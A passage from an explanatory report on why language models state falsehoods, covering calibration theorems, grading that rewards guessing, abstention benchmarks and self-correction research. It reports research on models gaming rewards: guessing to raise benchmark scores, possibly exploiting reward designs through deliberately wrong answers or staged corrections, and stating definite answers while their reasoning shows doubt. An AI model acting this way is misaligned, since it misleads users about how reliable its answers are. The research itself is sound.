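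The judging task is a test in which half the items are drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If |E| is the number of errors, the judge accepts a response when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of items it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is it valid?" The two error rates are related by

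err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors, and it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of responses the judge accepts, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

This is the gap between the share of the model's own text that falls in A and the share of training text that does.

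The inequality follows from the two mistakes the judge can make. First, it can accept an error. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors the judge accepts is no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them. Second, it can reject valid training text, meaning text outside A. The model writes text outside A as often as the training data contains it, apart from a difference of δ. At most |V| valid responses lie outside A, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so little of what it writes there can be valid. The rest of its output outside A must be errors. The inequality has a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

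Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training text, so there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It misclassifies only the valid date, which makes err_iiv ½. A is empty, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

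The judge is a mathematical device that uses the model's output probabilities. The theorem holds even if the model performs no such check before it writes.

### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

Suppose a model places 70% of its probability on responses in A, but only 60% of the training text falls there, so δ is 0.10. A developer could reduce the probability of every response in A by a small factor, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. This would lower the average training penalty, and Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty initially falls at a rate equal to δ. Such an adjustment can therefore lower the penalty whenever δ is above zero. Training adjusts the model to lower this same penalty, so a model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling should end up with a small δ.

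This argument is convincing, but it includes no measurement of δ in any real model. Both papers reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration of freely written statements, which is harder to measure because people can express one fact in many ways.

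A small δ is also a weak requirement. A model that gave every response the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though its probabilities would not distinguish true responses from false ones.

### Birthdays that appear only once

Nobody can count the facts that a body of text leaves out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share. If we remove one randomly chosen example from the training data, it will be new compared with the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of examples that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new.

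Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by the number of training examples, N. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, for which the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to any other. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training produces a model for which

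err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions. For birthdays it is 364. The table applies the formula to a singleton rate of 20%.

| Term | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2/364 | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | −1.5% | −11.8% |
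| Lower bound, before subtracting δ | 18.0% | 7.7% |

The whole difference comes from the third row, which allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. This allowance shrinks as the sample grows. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, it would exceed the singleton rate and the bound would be negative.

A smaller training set only weakens the guarantee, however; it doesn't make a model more truthful. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate as low as about 20.1% with 100 million examples, or 21.2% with one million. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach with the larger set is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%, close to the singleton rate.

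The theorem uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many others are missing from it. The unavoidable errors are about the missing facts, and a model may still remember every fact that appeared once.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that error rates may be even higher when this assumption fails, but a model would make fewer errors if users mostly asked about celebrities.

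Different kinds of fact can have very different singleton rates. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it wrote about. Titles of research papers rarely appear only once, because authors and indexes repeat them, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may do so because they have limited capacity to store facts.

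### Testing the theorem on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of training facts that appear only once, which they call the monofact rate. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing details such as an actor, a director and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%.

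The theorem implies that the last figure would be near 100% for a perfectly calibrated model. These models could stay far below that only because they were badly calibrated, and their miscalibration grew with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effects.

They also tested its implication that making a model less calibrated can make it more truthful. They trained T5-Small, a small language model from Google, on invented biographies, 27.65% of which appeared only once. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about what it had learned, and so less calibrated, but its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact held steady, whereas ordinary training would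 have kept improving it slightly.

The effect of repeating examples depended on when they were repeated and on the model's design. In two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Miscalibration lowers that minimum, but a badly calibrated model's error rate can still be above it.

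These models are all tiny by current standards, and the facts were deliberately arbitrary. Miao and Kearns leave open whether repetition would help or harm a model's ability to learn general rules, such as those for adding two numbers or counting the letters in a word.

### New statements that are true

The earlier proof assumes that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that under this assumption a model would almost never discover anything, because so few of all possible statements are true. Models have since proved open theorems, so the assumption can't hold for mathematics.

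Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If a model's statements on this frontier have a probability γ of being true, the model makes on average γ/(1 − γ) true statements, or "discoveries", for each false one. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5, and one for every nine falsehoods at γ = 0.1.

Giving probability to unseen statements leads a model to invent birthdays, but it also lets the model find something new. Researchers tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, counting only exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge ended. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more correct discoveries.

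Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out another simplification in Kalai and Vempala's framework, which defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. The definition does not refer to the world, or to rules, such as those of arithmetic, that would make one unseen statement true and another false.

### What the theorem explains about elementary errors

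Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic from their result. They call 572 < 120,523 a systematic fact, because a model can learn the rule behind it and apply it to numbers it has never seen. They find "no statistical reason" for pretraining to cause errors on such facts. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare the two kinds of fact to labels on pet photographs. A program can learn to label cats and dogs from enough examples, but no program can learn to label each animal with its birthday.

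Most elementary questions are about rules or very familiar facts. The singleton rate for facts like the capital of France must be close to zero, so the birthday theorem gives no reason to expect errors on them. Kalai and colleagues place miscounted letters in a separate category, "poor models", where a pattern exists but the model hasn't captured it. Their general inequality still applies to such errors but explains much less about them.

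Suppose a base model gives half its probability to the correct sum, 478 + 256 = 734, and half to 724. Count each of the other 999 numbers from 0 to 999 as a possible error. The judge accepts 734, which is right. It also accepts 724, but that is only one of 999 errors on the test, so err_iiv is 1/1998. Since |V|/|E| is 1/999 and δ is zero, the inequality becomes

err ≥ 2 × 1/1998 − 1/999 − 0 = 0

The model is wrong half the time, but the minimum error rate guaranteed by the inequality is zero. The inequality gives a high minimum when a model can't tell the right answer from hundreds of wrong ones, and a low minimum when it confuses the right answer with one near miss. Most of the addition errors in the earlier studies were near misses.

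Kalai and colleagues have another version for multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

C is the number of choices, and opt(G) is the lowest judging error that any model of a given type could achieve. If 724 and 734 were the only choices and no model of that type could tell them apart, opt(G) and the minimum error rate would both be ½. The formula has no calibration term, so it applies whether or not a model is well calibrated. But applying it to sums requires showing that models of this type can't distinguish the two answers. Not all transformers have this limitation, since Quirke and colleagues' small transformer learned to add reliably.

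The theorem therefore doesn't explain the cause of most elementary errors. It shows that a model that can't reliably tell correct sums from incorrect ones will write incorrect ones, but not why the model can't tell them apart. The cause has to lie elsewhere, such as noisy carries in arithmetic or, in spelling, letters hidden by tokenization.

Good calibration does not prevent a base model from stating falsehoods. Even when a calibrated model gives the correct answer to a sum a probability close to 1, sampling will occasionally produce a wrong answer. Always choosing the most probable answer would fix that error, but it wouldn't help with a birthday the model hasn't learned, because even the most probable date is almost certainly wrong.

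### Does writing one word at a time cause the errors?

Kalai and Vempala argue that training a model to predict the next word has the same objective as training it on whole documents, because the penalties on a document's tokens add up to the penalty on the whole document. They are replying to the many people who blame these falsehoods on next-word training.

The birthday argument never mentions words or tokens, and it would apply equally to a system that produced a whole biography at once.

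The reply is correct about the objective, but it doesn't account for limits on computation, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. They give the example of a book, which can be printed in order, one word at a time, even though its author revised it many times. A model with limited computation per token may write an opening that it can't complete truthfully, as GPT-4 did with prime numbers. Writing in order can therefore add errors, but a model that didn't write in order would still make the errors that the theorem predicts.

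### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood.

The theorem does not force such a system to make errors, because the system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Suppose the training text always gives a date when someone asks for a birthday, and a model always replies "I don't know". That reply makes up all of the model's text and none of the training text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on errors falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore call errors inevitable only for base models, and even then only if the model is calibrated and the facts are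 hard to learn.

Das and Srivastava asked whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement that wasn't in its training data. Assuming all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. To avoid hallucinating reliably, a model must repeat what it has seen or abstain.

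This conclusion is too strong for sums, because the assumption behind it fails. A calculator gives correct answers to sums that nobody has written down.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) distinguishes statistical theories of why hallucination is inevitable from those based on the limits of computation and those that treat a model as a compressed, imperfect store of knowledge. Xu and colleagues, cited in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), argue from the limits of computation that hallucination is innate to language models. Suzuki and colleagues reply that it can be made "statistically negligible". Either way, the limits of computation have little bearing on elementary errors, since ordinary programs can add numbers and count letters.

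Much of the disagreement disappears once a system may decline to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can avoid all false answers by always abstaining, but it would then be useless. The useful measure is the share of questions a system can answer without stating a falsehood. For elementary questions that share should be very high, because the answers are easy to work out or look up.

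A base model won't make this trade, because its training rewards it for predicting what people write. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to later training and grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but don't separate the two in an experiment.

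## How post-training and grading make models answer when unsure

A base model that hasn't learned someone's birthday writes one anyway. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. According to the calibration account, post-training often fails because developers reward and grade answers in a way that gives guessing a better average score than saying "I don't know".

### Measuring calibration

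The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum is over the groups, where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented answers in three groups.

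| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.07, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of seven percentage points. Nearly all of this gap comes from overconfidence in the top group.

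The result depends on whether researchers measure a model's confidence by token probabilities, agreement across samples or the percentage it states. Token probabilities suit multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025). If 35 of the 50 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

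These methods can give very different results for similar models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration by agreement and found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the base model Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.53 when asked to state its confidence on questions about supplied passages. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but a base model has not been trained to report percentages, so there is little reason to expect its figures to be accurate. When researchers say that post-training damages calibration, they usually mean calibration measured by token probabilities or agreement.

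### Before and after reinforcement learning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues did much of the early work at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the closest option to declining to answer on such a test. The largest model chose it too rarely.

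After a model answered a question, the team also showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. Without examples in the prompt, the probability the model assigned to "true" was usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities. With two options, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, and the most probable option stays the same. The training had therefore made the models overconfident without removing the information needed to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

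GPT-4's good calibration on multiple-choice questions also got worse with reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI plots reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. Some models are better calibrated than others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on medical exam questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

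A small example shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's evidence makes A right with a probability of 60%. The pretraining penalty is lowest, on average, if the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose a developer gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability q, its average reward is

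0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so a model that maximises it will answer A every time. Its token probability and its agreement across samples will both be 100%, while its accuracy stays at 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which stage of post-training worsens calibration. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which developers had also trained to prefer some answers over others using direct preference optimization (DPO), was much less well calibrated. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same penalty as pretraining and DPO does not, so the result fits the explanation that this penalty keeps models calibrated, though the evidence comes from a single family of models.

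Developers can undo much of this miscalibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), one model had an ECE of 0.195 after DPO, 0.113 after a temperature adjustment and 0.024 after further training that accounted for calibration. When the further training was optimized only for low calibration error, the ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than random guessing.

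### Why a guess always pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. They prove that under this kind of grading, no belief about the right answer makes "I don't know" the best response.

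*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response containing false statements.

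Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 30, the first model responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets three right. The second model scores 73% and the first 70%, although the second also gives 27 false answers. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from this incentive. The connection is more direct for reasoning models, because their training itself rewards guessing. Damani and colleagues point out that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

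### Confidence targets

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer is right with probability p, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so a model scores best by answering when its confidence exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise. The table shows the average score for answers with a 60% and a 99% chance of being right.

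| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% | Average score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.90 |

At a target of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3. The paper's text misprints this as 2, which is the penalty for a target of two thirds.

Earlier tests had also penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question, because otherwise nobody can say how cautious a model should be. They also want this done in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test would have little effect if nine others still rewarded guessing. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it correctly chooses whether to answer or abstain at every stated confidence target. Researchers can check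 this without asking the model for its confidence as a percentage.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reforming benchmark grading is necessary but not sufficient. On this view, the reform would be a useful addition rather than a requirement if post-training alone brought the error rate on a suitable abstention test below 10%.

To make a system abstain, a developer can train the answering model to decline or add a separate filter that withholds doubtful answers. The filter has the practical advantage of leaving the model's answers unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with such filters, using confidence targets and question sets that were absent from training. It distinguishes better selection of which answers to show from evidence that a model abstains reliably on new material.

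### Abstention in the models of 2026

One prominent test, AA-Omniscience, already penalises wrong answers. The company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), blames accuracy-based tests in much the same terms as Kalai and colleagues do.

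Leading models scored only slightly above zero in the first results (Artificial Analysis, 2025), meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a best score of 13, with only four of 40 models above zero.

A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test can't explain the improvement.

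Much of Claude's score comes from knowing more. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half of the time, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. When these models didn't give the right answer, they almost always gave a partial answer or none.

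The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. At a confidence target of 0.9, each wrong answer would lose nine points, and Claude's score would fall from 67 to about −29. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would stay above zero if it answered just over a quarter of the questions correctly. Claude might well abstain more often if the question stated the higher penalty, which is the reason for stating it. A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

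Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates in the first version of the test, and The Decoder's report on Gemini 3 Pro stressed that rates remained high. Google's newer models now do best. The ranking changed so quickly that guessing probably depends more on choices in post-training than on a fixed limit of the technology. However, none of the test's questions are elementary, so it can't show how a model behaves when it gets a simple sum wrong.

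### Questions that have no answer

Some unanswerable questions are elementary, and any adult would see that something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 sets. One set consists of school mathematics problems with everything before the final question removed. A problem about a boy who has 12 marbles and gives away five would become "How many marbles does he have left?" Other sets contain false premises, unsolved problems or questions about events after the model's training.

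The team tested 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. They counted a caveat or a request for missing details as abstention. A small language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 88% of the time. Abstention rates ranged from almost perfect on one set of unsolved questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones.

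Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the ordinary assistants they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often made up the missing information. Sometimes the chain of thought included expressions of doubt, but the final answer was definite. Longer reasoning generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention on unanswerable ones.

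This is what one would expect if developers had rewarded models only for right final answers, because no response to a training problem without an answer would be rewarded. However, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. Neither pair is current.

The study also shows that post-training can make a model more or less likely to guess, depending on the stage. Kirichenko and colleagues followed an open model, Tülu 3, through each stage of its post-training. Overall, the training made the model abstain more often when it should, except on questions with missing context. But the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, reduced abstention.

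When doubt appears in a model's chain of thought but not in its answer, the failure is one of control, so the calibration and self-monitoring accounts overlap here. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't state this. In such cases, a developer would only have to reward the model for including this information in its answer.

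### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that a confident mistake costs more than a doubtful one. Their model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading weather forecasts and other predictions. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

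A model might seem able to cheat by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer is right with probability p. The best confidence to state is q = p, and the average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success. Replacing the squared term with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining could make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0.

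The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and, for comparison, with the ordinary one. In one experiment the model answered questions from passages, some of which lacked the necessary information, and in another it solved mathematics problems. The last rows of the table show how the model trained on passages did on six other sets of questions. AUROC here measures how well the stated confidence distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

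| Questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Passages | Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Right answers and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six other sets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Right answers and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

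The new reward made the model's confidence much more accurate but left its answers about as accurate as before. More than a quarter of its mathematics answers were still wrong. A user could now tell that some of them were doubtful, but with an AUROC of 0.67, a wrong answer got a higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

Merely instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the ECE on passages from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A separate classifier, trained to judge the ordinary model's mathematics answers, matched the new model's ECE of 0.10 and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78, but it transferred less well to other subjects.

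The trained model's confidence estimates could still be inconsistent. If it answers the same question with 724 on one try and 734 on the next, its confidence in the two answers should add up to no more than 100%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the total often exceeded 100%, though less so than with ordinary training.

Accurate confidence scores can help correct some errors when a model answers the same question several times. Damani and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it, which was more accurate than a simple majority vote. Weighting can only help if at least one of the answers is right.

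### Confidence on easy questions that models get wrong

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still state a wrong sum with high confidence. Suppose it answers 1,000 easy sums, gives each answer a confidence of 99% and gets 990 right. Its ECE is zero, but its user still receives ten wrong sums at 99% confidence. Confidence targets wouldn't prevent these errors, since an answer with a 99% chance of being right is worth giving even when a mistake loses nine points. One confidently wrong sum is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, which has to be measured over many answers.

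Such evidence partly contradicts the calibration account on school mathematics. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models write out their reasoning, the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. The models were underconfident by this measure. Post-trained models were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on competition mathematics.

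According to the researchers, pretraining rewards a model for correcting its miscalibration, but the model can do this only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is easy for a question like the capital of France but hard for a problem that takes several steps, so calibration breaks down when the model has to reason. The errors on school problems were mostly scattered slips, so low agreement among repeated answers would reveal them and taking the most common answer would remove them.

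Other elementary errors fit the account better. DeepSeek-V3 gave different counts of the Ds in DEEPSEEK on different tries, which shows that it was unsure. It still answered every time, although the prompt's instruction was to give a number only if it knew.

The most direct measurements of confident errors come from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again after a short introduction. In one version, the user wrote like a child who needed help with a school project. When the model gave a wrong answer, the researchers measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and how much the meaning of its answers varied.

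The threshold for certainty was the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. In the child version, about 20% of the wrong answers from the base Mistral 7B model had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of those from the post-trained model had a probability above 0.9.

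A second introduction, which contained spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, and had the model answer as Bob, the weaker one. It also stated that guessing was better than leaving an answer blank. A model that answers wrongly after this introduction may be imitating Bob correctly, so the child version is better evidence.

The two versions are still useful together because their confident errors overlapped. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, 27% of the confident errors found in either version occurred in both, while random selections of the model's errors overlapped by less than 4%. Chance alone wouldn't explain this difference, so some questions tend to produce confident errors whatever the introduction. *HACK* (2025) reports the same pattern of models answering wrongly with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge, again in post-trained and larger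 models.

Simhi and colleagues tested models with at most 27 billion parameters on factual questions rather than arithmetic, so their percentages may not hold for current models. Their largest model was at least as certain of its errors as a smaller one from the same family. Such confident errors are a problem for the incentive argument, which explains why a model answers when it is in doubt. If a model gives its wrong answer a probability above 0.9, a reward for saying "I don't know" gives it no incentive to abstain. To correct the error, it would have to work through the question again and reach a different answer.

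## What changes when models are trained or given time to check their work

A model that has confidently given a wrong sum might get it right if it worked through the question again, but the explanations differ on what would make it correct itself. If the model has an error signal that it fails to use, asking it to review the answer should be enough, but without a signal it would need someone to point out the mistake. According to the statistical account, the model will tend to repeat a wrong answer that has a high probability until it tries another method, such as writing out the steps. According to the calibration account, a model with accurate confidence would revise its low-confidence answers and leave the others alone.

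### Asking for a second look

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested the simplest remedy by having models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on such problems, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

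Earlier studies had reported gains because their software had the right answer and stopped the reviews once the model reached it. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, correcting four of its nine wrong answers. But the software also kept the model from abandoning right answers, and a user can't do that without already knowing the answers.

The wording of the request caused some of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after a prompt to report any serious problems, which implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked it only to verify its answer and explain, its score fell by one question in 200. The neutral request did little harm but produced no net improvement, so the model evidently needed more than a reminder to check.

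### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A model reviewing its work can fail to find a mistake or fail to correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two steps separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks and marked the first mistake, if any, in each, mostly using human annotators, who agreed almost perfectly. They then asked five models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

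To test whether PaLM 2 could repair an answer, the researchers had it rewrite the marked step, up to eight times, until the new version differed from the original. PaLM 2 then completed the answer from there. As a control, the researchers did the same at a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Best model at finding the mistake | Wrong answers repaired from the marked step | Wrong answers repaired from a random step |
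|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44% | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 91% | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 75% | 37% | 22% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44% | 18% | 11% |
| Matching brackets | 44% | 18% | 5% |

Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct their mistakes and that finding them is the main obstacle. The second claim is better supported. Even when PaLM 2 restarted from the location of its mistake, it corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers on each task. In arithmetic, the task closest to the errors in this report, it left 82% of them wrong, and more than half of its corrections would probably also have happened if it had restarted from a random step. The software didn't tell PaLM 2 what was wrong, but only sampled from it again.

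*LLMs cannot spot math errors*, a 2025 paper, reports that even top-performing models still struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution.

### Rewarding a better second answer

If models check their work poorly because training never taught them to do it, a developer could reward them for checking it well. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a method called SCoRe. The model attempts a problem, receives a message saying there might be an error, and tries again. The message is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

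Ordinary rewards for right answers didn't work, because a model can earn them by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it. SCoRe avoids this in two stages. The first rewards the second answer while holding the first close to what the untrained model would write. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds α to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α. A model could in principle exploit this by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it, but the trained model's first answers became more accurate.

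The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns give shares of all the problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for self-correction | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Examples of successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
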